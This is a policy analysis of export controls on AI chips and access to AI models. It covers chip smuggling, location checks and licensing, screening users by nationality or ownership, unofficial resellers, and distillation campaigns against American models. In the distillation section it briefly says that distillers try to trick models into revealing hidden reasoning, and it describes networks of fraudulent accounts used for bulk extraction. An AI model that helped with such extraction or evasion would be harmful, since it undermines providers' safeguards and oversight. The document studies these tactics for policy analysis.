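Neither measure reaches the many chips smuggled into China. The newest estimate comes from SemiAnalysis, whose model tracks the production and destination of AI chips. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) repeats SemiAnalysis's finding that restricted Nvidia chips with a total power demand of more than 1.5 gigawatts ended up in China. The estimate excludes the weaker chips that Nvidia designed for China to stay within American limits.

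If an H100 needs 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, 1.5 gigawatts would run about 1.1 million H100s. The total in H100-equivalents would be higher if many of the chips were newer models, which do more work per watt. SemiAnalysis's estimate is therefore probably above Epoch AI's middle figure of 660,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. The two are still compatible, because Epoch AI's range is wide and smugglers had most of another year to bring in chips.

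Smuggling and legal renting can involve the same company. Megaspeed rents out chips in South-East Asia, and investigators suspect it of also diverting chips to China. Johnson cites reports that a Megaspeed executive helped arrange $12 billion in chip deals with Nvidia. According to ABC News, the Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. Nvidia stopped selling to the company the next month, and American agents and Singapore police inspected its sites together. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation.

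Singapore also investigated possible false declarations about servers that went through its territory to Malaysia. An inspector can count the servers in a data centre on the day of a visit, but cannot prove where they will be a month later. Yang's discussion with Leong points to a $7.5 billion gap in the alleged flow of chips, which suggests that other intermediaries were involved and that closing down one company would stop only part of the trade.

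### Checking where a chip is

A chip could help to prove its own location. The usual proposal gives each chip a secret digital key and places trusted servers around the world. A server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with its key and sends it back, and the server measures how long this takes. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply after *t* milliseconds proves that the chip is no further away than

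> distance in kilometres = 100 × t

If a server in Singapore gets a reply from a chip within 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within 1,000 kilometres. A chip in Johor could easily reply that quickly. One on the Chinese island of Hainan, about 1,900 kilometres away, would need at least 19 milliseconds. A slow reply doesn't prove that the chip is farther away, because it might be in Johor with a bad connection. The operator would then have to try again, use another server or allow an inspection.

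The method has weaknesses. Someone who extracts a chip's secret key can use another machine in Johor to respond in the chip's place. The owner of a smuggled chip can also disconnect it from the internet, and the check then shows that the chip is missing but not where it went. Investigators would still learn which buyer to question, months or years sooner than they do now.

Location checks do nothing about renting, however. A chip in Johor that works for a Chinese developer all day would pass every test.

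The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require exported AI chips to have location verification and make sellers report chips that turn up in the wrong place. Chip tracking had not become law by mid-November 2026, when ABC News listed it among the proposals senators were pursuing.

Nvidia objects to building government controls into its products. In August 2025 its chief security officer, David Reber, argued that a built-in back door or kill switch would give hackers a single weakness to attack and damage trust in American technology. This is a strong argument against a remote off switch, but a weaker one against a location check, which only needs the chip to sign a number. Nvidia seems to accept part of that distinction. In December 2025 it said it had developed optional software that customers can use to check where their chips are, based on the same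 kind of timing. Smugglers would not install optional software, so it helps honest owners find stolen or diverted chips more than it helps the government enforce its rules.

China treats even the discussion of such features as a security threat. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market, could be tracked or shut down remotely. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors. Beijing has also objected to other American controls, including BIS's mid-2026 guidance on foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. Liu (2026), in *What does Washington’s latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?*, reports that lawyers saw the guidance more as a clarification than a new restriction.

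### Chips that need permission to keep running

A more powerful proposal is to build chips that work only while they have a valid licence. The manufacturer or a government agency would digitally sign a licence for each chip, allowing it to run for a set period, such as 90 days, or for a set number of operations. The chip would check the signature, and would stop or slow down when the licence ran out. The owner could load the licence from a file, so the chip would not need an internet connection.

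Such chips would give the licensing government control over installed hardware that it can now influence only through operators and future sales. It could refuse to renew the permits of a data centre that served barred customers, and a smuggled chip would stop working within one licence period. But the chips would not reveal who was renting them, so the agency would still have to learn that from the data centre's records, an inspection or an informant.

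Greater power to cut off chips also brings greater dangers. Anyone who stole the signing key could keep any chip running, and a technical failure at the agency could stop hospitals and banks in dozens of countries. A long grace period would reduce the risk of such outages, but would also give smugglers more time. The main objection for foreign buyers is political. A country that bought chips to protect itself from a cutoff of hosted models would still need Washington's continuing consent to run its own data centres. It might well choose slower Huawei chips instead, or insist that an allied or international body share control of the signing key.

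Permits would also take time to matter, because existing chips would mostly keep working without them. Nvidia might be able to add the requirement to some of them by updating their built-in software, but smugglers could refuse the updates. But if the world's stock of AI compute kept growing 2.6-fold a year, as Li measured for raw 8-bit compute, chips made before the requirement would account for only about 15% of it after two years.

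## Telling permitted users from barred ones

If chips needed a licence to run, a government could shut down a data centre by withholding it, but that would cut off the centre's permitted customers along with the barred ones. To cut off only some users, the government needs a test that the provider can apply to each of them. In June 2026 Anthropic had no such test for whether a user was foreign, so Americans lost access to Fable 5 as well.

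### Location, nationality, employer and owner

A rule can bar people based on their location, citizenship or employer, or on who owns the company that has the account. Suppose a provider wants to keep its model from Russia. A Russian programmer who lives in New Zealand and works for a local firm passes a location test but fails a nationality test. Her New Zealand neighbour, who works from home for a Moscow bank, passes both but fails an employer test. The staff of a German engineering company may pass all three but fail an ownership test, because a Russian holding company owns most of its shares. A French aid worker on a trip to Moscow fails only the location test.

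The right test depends on the purpose of the cutoff. A location test suits coercion, because most of the people who would feel the loss live in the target country, but it hardly hinders a spy, who can connect from anywhere. A nationality test bars emigrants who may have left because they opposed their government, and lets through citizens of friendly countries who work for a hostile government. An employer test better addresses the worry that a company will pass on what it learns to its government, but people change jobs, and a personal account seldom shows where its holder works. An ownership test is based on who can give the company orders, which matters most for that worry but is also the hardest to find out.

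### What a provider can find out

Providers cannot observe most of these facts directly and have to infer them from signals. The delays in the table are rough estimates.

| Signal | What it establishes | How it misleads | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network address | Where the connection joins the public internet | A virtual private network changes it | No delay and little loss of privacy |
| Payment | The country of the bank or card issuer | People keep cards from countries they have left, and free accounts have none | Little delay, but people without an accepted card can't sign up |
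| Identity document | A person's name and age, and citizenship if it is a passport | It does not show an employer, and someone else may use the account | Minutes; the user hands over sensitive data, and some leave |
| Business registration | That a company exists, and where | It may not name the owners | Hours or days; informal groups have no papers |
| Ownership records | Who controls the company | Chains of owners can run through countries with closed registers | Days or weeks; owners may object to disclosure |
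| Pattern of use | Language, working hours, volume and links to other accounts | It gives only a probability | No delay, but the provider has to monitor users, and mistakes are hard to dispute |

A user's network address is the easiest signal to check, but it is also among the easiest to change. People in mainland China and Hong Kong had been reaching ChatGPT through virtual private networks and other companies' apps, and developers there sent their requests through servers abroad, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI to further block access by mainland China, Hong Kong-based developers*. The address can also make a permitted user look barred, as with an employee in Berlin whose company routes all its traffic through an office in Shanghai.

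An identity document is harder to fake but often does not prove citizenship. OpenAI's help page *API Organization Verification* lists driving licences and residence permits among the accepted documents. Anthropic also accepts driving licences, which American states issue to foreign students and workers. Even if Anthropic had checked every user's identity document before June 2026, it would have had to ask many of them for a second one to find out whether the order covered them.

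Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* explains that an outside company, Persona, collects and holds the images of users' documents and faces, and that Anthropic can view them on Persona's systems when needed, for example to review an appeal. Anthropic does not train its models on the images. Users have still objected to Persona's data retention policies and its ties to the investor Peter Thiel, who has also invested in Anthropic, according to SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026).

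Monitoring patterns of use takes none of the user's time, but the provider may have to look at what people ask. Ansari (2026) argues in *Beyond Training* that monitoring individual requests raises sharper privacy problems than monitoring training runs, and that the law on it is less developed than the technology.

### Users behind another company's software

All these signals describe whoever holds the account or sends the request. For the insurance clerk in Nairobi, the Kenyan software company does both, and even the network address belongs to the company's server.

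Identity checks are easier for training than for inference. A cloud company that hosts a large training run deals with one customer who commits to using many chips for a long time. Inference, as Ansari points out, involves a huge number of small requests, many of which software generates automatically. If three employees in two countries give work to the same AI agent, there may be no single user whose nationality anyone could check.

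Even the developer of an application may not know who is using it. In 2024 OpenAI warned one developer that some of his requests came from countries it does not support. He wanted to block that traffic but had several secret keys for different projects and did not know how to tell which of them it came through, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI to restrict API access for unsupported countries in July*.

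Businesses had a similar problem when they lost access to Fable 5. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a guide from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advised them to search their sales platforms, coding tools and automated workflows for anything that could call the model. Some software switches to the newest model automatically, so a company could have been using Fable 5 without anyone choosing it. The guide also suggested checking whether an outside supplier might keep sending requests to a suspended model.

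If an order exempts Americans, much of the checking falls to employers. Baker McKenzie, another law firm, advised American companies to work out which of their staff in the United States could keep using a restricted model. Employers that already handle controlled technology may have records of their staff's citizenship. Most others would have to start asking, which could lead to complaints of discrimination.

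Cloud platforms put one more company between the model's developer and the user. Anthropic's ban on Chinese-owned companies also covers those that use Claude through other companies' clouds, according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic Bars Companies Majority-Owned by Chinese Entities from Buying its AI Services*. But the cloud company may be the only one that knows who these customers are, in which case Anthropic has to rely on that company's records or checks.

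A developer could require by contract that every software company that uses its model check its own users and mark each request as coming from a permitted person, without giving a name. That would protect users' privacy, but a careless or dishonest company could mark everything as permitted, and a small one might not be able to afford the checks. The developer could also block a company's whole application, which is much simpler but cuts off its permitted users too.

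### What AI companies check now

OpenAI first used location to identify barred users. In June 2024 it told developers in China that it would begin enforcing an existing policy in July by blocking their access (BNN Bloomberg, 2024). Alibaba and another Chinese developer, Zhipu AI, responded by inviting the affected developers to switch to their models. The block gave these rivals a ready group of potential customers, though OpenAI probably could not have kept many of them without changing its policy.

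OpenAI added an identity check for organisations in April 2025. To get access to more advanced models, someone from the organisation has to show a government document from a country OpenAI supports, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025). Each person can verify only one account or organisation, which makes it harder to open dozens of accounts. OpenAI now also checks some businesses against official registration or tax records.

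Organisations that fail OpenAI's check keep the access they already had, so a mistaken rejection does less harm than a ban would. But OpenAI warns that nobody can manually override a result or give details of the decision. In a post on OpenAI's developer forum, *Organization could not be verified*, one paying customer described trying a passport, a driving licence and a national identity card without success. The error message mentioned an expired link, so the fault was probably technical, but the customer still could not use the o3 model.

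Anthropic added an ownership test in September 2025 after finding that Chinese companies were using Claude through subsidiaries in other countries. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) argues that the law in countries such as China can force companies to share data or work with intelligence services, wherever they operate and whatever their staff want. The company was also worried about distillation. The test barred organisations controlled by companies from unsupported regions, including any in which such companies directly or indirectly own more than 50%. An executive acknowledged to the *Financial Times* that this would affect Anthropic's revenue, according to Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025).

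The 50% figure is only one example of control. If a Chinese company owns 60% of a Singaporean firm, which owns 60% of a French one, the Chinese company's share of the French firm's profits is only 36%. But it can still choose the management of both firms, so the French firm would probably fail the test. A provider that checked only the French register would see only the Singaporean owner.

This policy also affects such companies' employees abroad. In November 2026 Russian news outlets and Telegram channels reported that Anthropic was about to cut off employees of Russian companies even if they worked in other countries. Meduza's *Russian media outlets are reporting a ‘new’ Claude AI ban* (2026) pointed out that the rule had been in place since the previous year. Many of those affected had evidently not noticed, perhaps because Anthropic had not been checking them.

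Anthropic announced identity checks in April 2026, according to TechRadar's *Claude wants your passport as identity verification to access 'certain capabilities'*. In June a spokesman told TechCrunch that only the small subset of users whose accounts the company had flagged but not banned would have to show a document. Anthropic is also introducing business checks, which require an organisation to give its legal name, address and registration number.

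### The Russian passport complaints

In October 2026 many users in Russia, which Anthropic does not serve, lost access to Claude. They began reporting blocked accounts on 1 October, according to The Moscow Times' *Пользователи ИИ от Claude в России пожаловались на блокировку аккаунтов* (2026). One was Roman Maresov, head of e-commerce at the Russian internet company Yandex. Another had paid $200 a month for more than a year without being caught by whatever location checks Anthropic was using. Anthropic mentioned suspicious signals in its messages but did not identify them.

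Later that month, Russians in countries where Claude is officially available complained too. Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned* (2026) collected posts by people who had lost their accounts after showing Russian documents. A subscriber in New Zealand on a four-year visa said Anthropic suspended their account immediately after they submitted a passport, two days after charging them. Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026) relayed similar complaints from Georgia and Armenia but found no independent evidence that nationality alone was the reason. Anthropic's published rules do not list Russian citizenship as a ground for suspension.

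The timing suggests that the passport played some part, at least in the New Zealand case. It may have been one of several signals, along with a Russian bank card or an earlier login from Moscow. But the complaints can't show how many Russians kept their accounts. Anthropic had presumably flagged these accounts before asking for documents, and people who pass a check have no reason to post about it. A user who gets no explanation can't tell whether to send a residence permit, a letter from an employer or nothing.

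### What US rules ask of cloud and chip companies

The US government has tried to make cloud companies identify their foreign customers. In a January 2021 executive order, President Trump told the Commerce Department to propose a rule requiring this, which it did three years later in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). American companies that rent out computers would have had to verify the identities of foreign customers and their owners, including anyone who held at least 25% of the customer or had substantial control over it, according to Fenwick's *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements*. They would also have been responsible for their foreign resellers' checks (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2024).

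The industry group i2Coalition (2024) objected that the proposal ignored "market realities" about who has access to customer information, and that it gave too little guidance on what an adequate "risk-based" check would involve. The first objection is strong, because an American company cannot verify a reseller's customers if the reseller withholds their names. Lawfare also pointed out that allies might resent an American law that made their companies identify themselves to use a computer, perhaps one in their own country.

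The proposal seems to have stalled. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws, lists it as not enacted, based on a copy from March 2025. VOVE ID's *KYC for Cloud and AI Providers*, a 2026 post by a company that sells identity checks, still describes the final rule as forthcoming, with cloud companies expected to have a year to comply. The proposal rested partly on President Biden's executive order on AI, which President Trump has since revoked.

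A narrower rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), has been in force since 15 January 2026. Under it, the Bureau (BIS) no longer presumes it will refuse applications to sell Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China. The seller must give BIS a list of remote users from China and certain other places, and describe how the buyer checks its customers. The buyer must keep out military and intelligence users, weapons programmes and parties on certain US restriction lists. If it rents the chips out, it must also promise not to pass models trained on them to anyone not named in the application, unless BIS agrees.

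The rule covers chips rented for inference as well as training. It seems to apply only to whoever rents them, so the list would include a Chinese company that rents H200s to run a chatbot, but not the chatbot's users. BIS also seems to expect little extra work, predicting 100 more applications a year and 28.3 more hours of paperwork in total, or 17 minutes per application. That is too little time to trace a cloud company's customers to their ultimate parents, though it may be enough to fill in a form.

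American rules and company policies also differ on who counts as Chinese. Suppose a Chinese businessman owns 30% of a company headquartered in Singapore with no parent company. The 2024 proposal would have required a cloud provider to identify him. Anthropic's policy would probably let the company use Claude, unless he controlled it in some other way. Under the November 2026 rule on rented chips, which depends on where the customer and its ultimate parent are headquartered, the company would not count as Chinese.

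### Screening 100 million accounts

Even an accurate test can block more permitted users than barred ones. Suppose a provider has 100 million accounts, of which 1% belong to barred users. Its test catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. The provider then blocks 900,000 barred accounts and misses 100,000. It also blocks 1.98 million permitted accounts, which make up more than two-thirds of all the accounts it blocks.

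The share of blocked accounts that are really barred is

> b × c ÷ (b × c + (1 − b) × w)

where *b* is the share of all accounts that are barred, *c* the share of those that the test catches, and *w* the share of permitted accounts that it wrongly flags. With the numbers above, the result is 31%. Raising *c* from 90% to 99% lifts it only to 33%. Reducing *w* from 2% to 0.2% lifts it to 82%, because almost all the accounts belong to permitted users.

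Testing the remaining accounts again makes matters worse, because only about one in a thousand still belongs to a barred user. A second test, just as accurate but based on other signals, would find 90,000 of these 100,000 barred users and wrongly block another 1.94 million people.

A provider can reduce the errors by requiring two signals to agree before it blocks anyone. If both signals have the error rates above and their mistakes are unrelated, the provider catches 81% of barred accounts and wrongly flags 0.04% of the others, or 39,600 accounts. In practice, both signals are often wrong about the same person. A Russian emigrant, for example, may have a Russian bank card, write in Russian and connect from Moscow when visiting family.

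A provider could also use the automatic test only to decide whom to look at more closely, or check only large customers. The table compares these options. It assumes that an identity check stops 80% of the barred users it is applied to, and that 5% of permitted users fail or refuse it. It also assumes that the provider has 200,000 large customers, 1% of them barred, and that staff who review flagged customers are right 95% of the time.

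| Accounts checked | Barred accounts blocked | Permitted accounts blocked | Barred accounts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, automatic test only | 900,000 | 1,980,000 | 100,000 |
| All, then an identity check for those flagged | 720,000 | 99,000 | 280,000 |
| Large customers only, automatic test only | 1,800 | 3,960 | 998,200 |
| Large customers only, then a staff review of those flagged | 1,710 | 198 | 998,290 |

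Adding the identity check prevents 95% of the wrongful blocks but lets 180,000 more barred users through. A provider would rather not ask every user for a passport, because if 5% of permitted users failed or refused, it would lose 4.95 million customers, far more than the automatic test blocks by mistake.

Checking only large customers misses almost every barred account but may still stop much of the barred use. If large customers account for 60% of all computing, and large barred customers account for 60% of barred use, the version with a staff review would stop about half of the barred use. The workload is also manageable, since at two hours per case about seven people could review the 5,760 flagged customers in a year. Reviewing all 2.88 million accounts from the first row would take about 3,400 people.

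This approach suits a government that wants to stop a rival from running large numbers of agents or copying a model, since both need heavy use. It would do much less against spies, who may need only a few ordinary accounts. Blocking a country's network addresses may be enough to put pressure on the country as a whole, because the pressure does not depend on catching everyone.

The assumed 90% is also optimistic for determined opponents. Ansari rated 20 ways of governing AI at the inference stage and found that the technology for 15 of them is already in commercial use. But they work only if the company running the model cooperates and the user has no more than moderate skill. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a companion paper, notes that a refused customer can also divide the work among several providers. Other customers pass the checks under someone else's name.

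### Starting from a list of approved users

A provider can avoid mass screening by shutting everyone out at first and admitting users one by one. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) describes how this could work for AI models useful in cyber defence. An organisation applies and, for higher levels of access, explains what it wants to do and names the staff who will do it. The developer or an outside body investigates the applicant and decides whether to grant access. Approved staff then log in with a physical security key, and for the riskiest models they may have to use a secured terminal in a controlled building.

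The United States restored access to Mythos 5 in much the same way in June 2026. The method works for hundreds or perhaps thousands of organisations, but not for a service open to the public. It also favours organisations with the staff to fill in applications and wait for an answer, so a large bank would probably get access long before a small hospital that needs the help more.

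## How access leaks through resellers, front companies and model copying

People in barred countries often reach a provider's models through somebody else's account, and the provider's screening can miss them because the requests seem to come from an ordinary customer. Some pay a reseller abroad. Others go through their employer's subsidiary in a permitted country, share one subscription among colleagues, or use a local app that forwards their questions to an American model.

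These routes survive partly because they save money. Subscriptions have a flat price because most subscribers use them lightly, so a team that shares one pays very little per request. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), a September advisory from the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI, reports that Chinese AI companies bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among developers. Closing accounts makes reselling more expensive but seldom ends it, because resellers plan for closures. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes one network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and opened a new one whenever the company banned an old one.

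### ChatGPT in papers from barred countries

The most careful measurement of AI use despite a ban covers ChatGPT in 2022 and 2023, so it is now mainly of historical interest. OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in China, Russia or Iran, and new users needed a network address and a phone number from a permitted country. Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy (2024), in *Where there's a will there's a way*, looked for signs of ChatGPT use in preprints, which are papers that scientists post before peer review. They had ChatGPT polish thousands of abstracts written before its release, then trained a classifier to tell the polished versions from the originals. This was fairly easy at the time because ChatGPT overused words such as "delve".

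They then applied the classifier to preprints in biology, medicine, physics, computing and other fields. By August 2023 it flagged about 22% of preprints from China and 11% of those from countries with legal access. The first big Chinese chatbot opened to the general public only at the end of that month, so it cannot explain the gap. The classifier also flagged 2–4% of preprints from before ChatGPT existed, but this error rate was no higher for barred countries.

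Scientists in China may have needed more help with English, in which case they might have used ChatGPT even more without the ban. Bao and colleagues tested this by comparing only Asian countries where English is not an official language, and found that use was still 2.2 percentage points higher in the barred countries. This is reassuring but not decisive, because South Korean and Chinese scientists differ in more than their access to ChatGPT.

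The ban may have worked better at first, because resellers and shared accounts needed time to spread. In the first ten weeks, before other chatbots were available, the study found no significant difference, though for one of its two sets of preprints the margin of error includes a reduction of more than four points. Polishing an abstract takes only a request or two, so the study measures how many scientists got access but not how much work they could do with it.

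### What unofficial resellers deliver

Researchers still rely on unofficial access. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined the published code behind papers at two leading AI conferences in 2024. Of the 92 projects that called a language model over the internet, 21 went through an unofficial reseller. A search for the same resellers' addresses in other code identified 17 services and 187 papers that had used them. Most of these papers' authors worked in places with restricted access, such as China. Individuals who did not clearly identify themselves ran 15 of the services, and four of the 17 have since closed.

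A reseller can charge for an expensive model and supply a cheap one. Zhang and colleagues checked eight models at each of three popular services by fingerprinting, which involves sending a fixed set of questions and comparing the answers with those of known models. In 11 of the 24 cases, the answers matched a different model from the one advertised. When they tested the method on services they had set up themselves, it was right 96% of the time, so test errors can explain very few of the mismatches.

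That failure rate makes the leak look smaller than it is. Two of the eight models came from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, so customers had paid for an American model in 18 cases. Seven of those failed, but in four of those seven the reseller seems to have supplied another American model, sometimes a better one. The other three matched a Chinese open-weight model. Buyers of GPT-5, the most advanced OpenAI model in the test, did worst, because two of the three services appeared to replace it with a small Chinese model.

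A model bought through a reseller can perform badly even when it is the one advertised. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 84% of medical exam questions correctly through Google's own service, but only about 37% through each of the three resellers, although its fingerprint matched. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the resellers had reduced the time the model spends reasoning to save money. Price did not predict quality either. Barred users therefore get access that may fail without warning, which a student can tolerate much more easily than a hospital can. The audit covered only three services in late 2025, and resellers can change what they supply at any time.

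### How distillation transfers ability

A reseller passes on a model's answers one at a time. In distillation, a developer uses those answers to train a model of its own, so the gain lasts. The stronger model is called the teacher and the weaker one the student.

The developer first picks tasks that the student does badly, such as fixing faults in large programs, and sends many of them to the teacher. It discards poor answers and trains the student on the rest. For each token in the teacher's answer, the student estimates how likely every possible next token is. Training adjusts the student's weights to reduce

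> loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) ÷ n

where *p₁* to *pₙ* are the probabilities that the student gave to the tokens the teacher actually chose. If the student gave each of them a probability of 10%, the loss is 2.3. If training raises that to 80%, the loss falls to 0.22, and the student will now write something close to the teacher's answer. With enough varied examples, it also gets better at similar tasks it has not seen.

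Answers that include the teacher's reasoning are more useful for training, because the student also learns how to reach the result. Anthropic normally shows users only a summary of its models' reasoning, and distillers try to trick the models into revealing the rest. A developer can also have the teacher grade the student's repeated attempts at a task, then train the student to reinforce the best ones. Anthropic found that DeepSeek had used Claude in this way. In principle, this method can make the student better than the teacher, because judging an answer is often easier than producing one.

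Improving one skill can take surprisingly little data. In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University turned about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 into 10,750 training examples in two languages, and used them to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a republished Reuters investigation, describes the project. Training takes about six operations per weight for every token. If each example had 2,000 tokens, one pass through the data would take

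> 6 × 72 billion × 21.5 million ≈ 9.3 × 10¹⁸ operations

An H100 that does 400 trillion useful operations per second would need about six and a half hours.

### What a copy lacks

Distillation requires a student model that has already been trained on a large amount of text. Suppose a campaign collects 150 million answers of 1,000 tokens each, or 150 billion tokens. That is only 1% of 15 trillion tokens, a plausible amount of text for training a large model from scratch. A company without the chips to train on the other 99% would have no student good enough to learn from the answers. Distillation lets a company skip much of the research and trial and error that went into the teacher model, but little of this basic training.

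A student model also learns nothing about tasks that nobody gave the teacher or that the teacher refused. Chinese developers may have run into this problem with hacking. The US advisory alleges that Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Woodward and Rogoyski report that when the British and American governments tested K3 in July 2026 on 41 known flaws in a widely used piece of browser software, it never gained full control of the program, while the best closed models did so in about 20 cases. K3 completed a simulated attack on a company once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models did so six or seven times. Fable 5's safeguards block many such requests, which may have kept this skill from spreading. But the testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, and nobody outside Moonshot knows how K3 would have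 done without the alleged copying.

Safeguards do not transfer reliably to the copy. A student model trained on answers to programming questions learns to program but does not necessarily learn what to refuse, and its developer may not want it to. The copy also starts to become outdated as soon as it is made. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, argued in April 2026 that the abilities of distilled models may not last as American companies get better at blocking distillation, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The Shanghai researchers similarly warned that relying too much on distillation could leave developers waiting for other companies' breakthroughs.

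### The campaigns that companies have reported

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures. In February 2026 it accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, each consisting of a request and its answer. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba used 25,000 fake accounts* reports that in June Anthropic told two US senators that Alibaba had used that many accounts for 28.8 million exchanges.

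Anthropic's next account was much larger. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic детально описує кампанії кібершпигунства від Alibaba, Moonshot AI та DeepSeek* that these included five distillation campaigns with nearly 200 million exchanges, of which 151 million involved Alibaba. The two Alibaba counts cover overlapping months, so adding them might count some exchanges twice. Google has reported a smaller case, with 100,000 queries to Gemini, according to Lawfare.

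The last column of the table compares each figure with 500 million AI exchanges a day, which is what ten million workers would generate at fifty each.

| Reported campaign | Exchanges | Accounts | Share of one day's use by ten million workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unnamed, against Gemini | 100,000 | Not published | 0.02% |
| DeepSeek, before February 2026 | Over 150,000 | Not published | 0.03% |
| Moonshot, before February 2026 | Over 3.4 million | Hundreds | 0.7% |
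| MiniMax, before February 2026 | Over 13 million | Not published | 2.6% |
| Alibaba, April to June 2026 | 28.8 million | 25,000 | 5.8% |
| Alibaba, May to July 2026 | 151 million | Not published | 30% |

Anthropic linked the February campaigns to particular companies through network addresses, payment methods and details of the requests, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It watched MiniMax's campaign as it happened, and saw the company move nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

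By September the methods had become more elaborate. Some developers secretly sent their own customers' requests to Claude, and some bought records of other people's conversations from resellers, according to ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026). An office worker who drafts letters through a reseller may be unknowingly supplying training data to a Chinese developer.

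The US advisory named six companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. According to the three agencies, the companies have taken billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The agencies published little of their evidence, and some details look careless. They say DeepSeek copied GPT-5, among other models, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but GPT-5 came out in August 2025, months after R1. DeepSeek could have used it for later versions of V3. Their list for Moonshot also includes an open-weight model, gpt-oss-20b.

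Fable 5 had been available for only about 18 days, three in June and fifteen in July, when Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July. Moonshot could have used Fable 5's answers in the last stage of training, which can be quick, but hardly for most of K3's development. If the agencies' claim about the two models is right, a few weeks of access to a new model is enough to help a rival.

### How much of China's progress comes from copying

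An American official told Reuters that Washington considers large-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed and described it as one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Anthropic takes a position between the two, saying that Chinese advances depend "in significant part" on American models.

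Chinese officials defend distillation as a standard technique. At talks in Chengdu in July 2026, they told American officials they were open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no firm promises, according to AsiaOne. The Chinese embassy had called the White House's accusations in April "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial scale campaigns*. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found that Beijing encourages distillation, mainly to make AI cheaper for manufacturers, but does not tell companies to copy American models.

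The officials are right about the technique, since developers everywhere distil their own large models into smaller ones, as Anthropic acknowledges, and the practice is not illegal in itself. Prominent American developers also now build products on Chinese open models, Hsiao (2026) reports in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*. But the owners of those models published them for others to use, whereas Anthropic bars Chinese companies from its service and forbids customers to train competing models without permission. The fake accounts and stolen payment cards are much harder to defend than the training method.

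None of the published figures shows how much distillation matters, because they count requests, and a few good examples can improve a model more than a huge number of poor ones. The Chinese companies could test the effect directly by training the same model with and without the American models' answers, but they have no reason to publish the results. Those involved also have a stake in the answer. Anthropic, for example, supports chip controls, and rapid Chinese progress looks like a weaker argument against those controls if it came from copying.

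MiniMax's quick switch to a new Claude model is good evidence that at least one company valued up-to-date access highly. But distillation needs large base models, which Chinese developers could not have trained by copying alone. Copying probably narrows the gap by months but does not explain how they got close. If so, a cutoff that stopped copying would widen the gap somewhat but would not stop Chinese progress.

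### Copying a model and running an economy

A leak can be large for one purpose and tiny for another. Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would cover less than a third of one day's use by ten million workers. Spread over the 92 days from May to July, they average about 1.6 million a day, enough for 33,000 workers, or 0.3% of the ten million.

This comparison could mislead because exchanges vary in length. A request to repair a large program may use far more tokens than a question about a letter. If the average exchange in the campaign was ten times as long as an office worker's, the same traffic would have served 330,000 workers, or about 3% of the ten million. To serve all ten million through accounts that each handle fifty exchanges a day, resellers would need ten million accounts, or 500 networks as large as the one Anthropic found, which would be very hard to hide.

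So the claim holds for direct use, because an amount of access that helps a rival copy a model cannot replace normal service for a whole economy. But the copy can, if the country has the chips to run it. If the ten million workers' answers average 1,000 tokens and they ask their questions over an eight-hour day, the chips would have to produce about 17 million tokens per second. If each H100 can produce 1,000 tokens per second but runs at half capacity on average, that takes about 35,000 H100s. The true number depends heavily on the size of the model.

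Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's Horinger campus alone has more than twice that much capacity, so China could turn a modest leak into a service for millions of people. A country in the Compute Desert could not. It would do better to download an open-weight model than to copy a closed one, since it would need to find chips either way. A government can tolerate some resale if it only wants to put pressure on such a country, but if it wants to keep China behind, it has to worry about a leak equal to a few hours of normal use.

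### Signs that a cutoff is leaking

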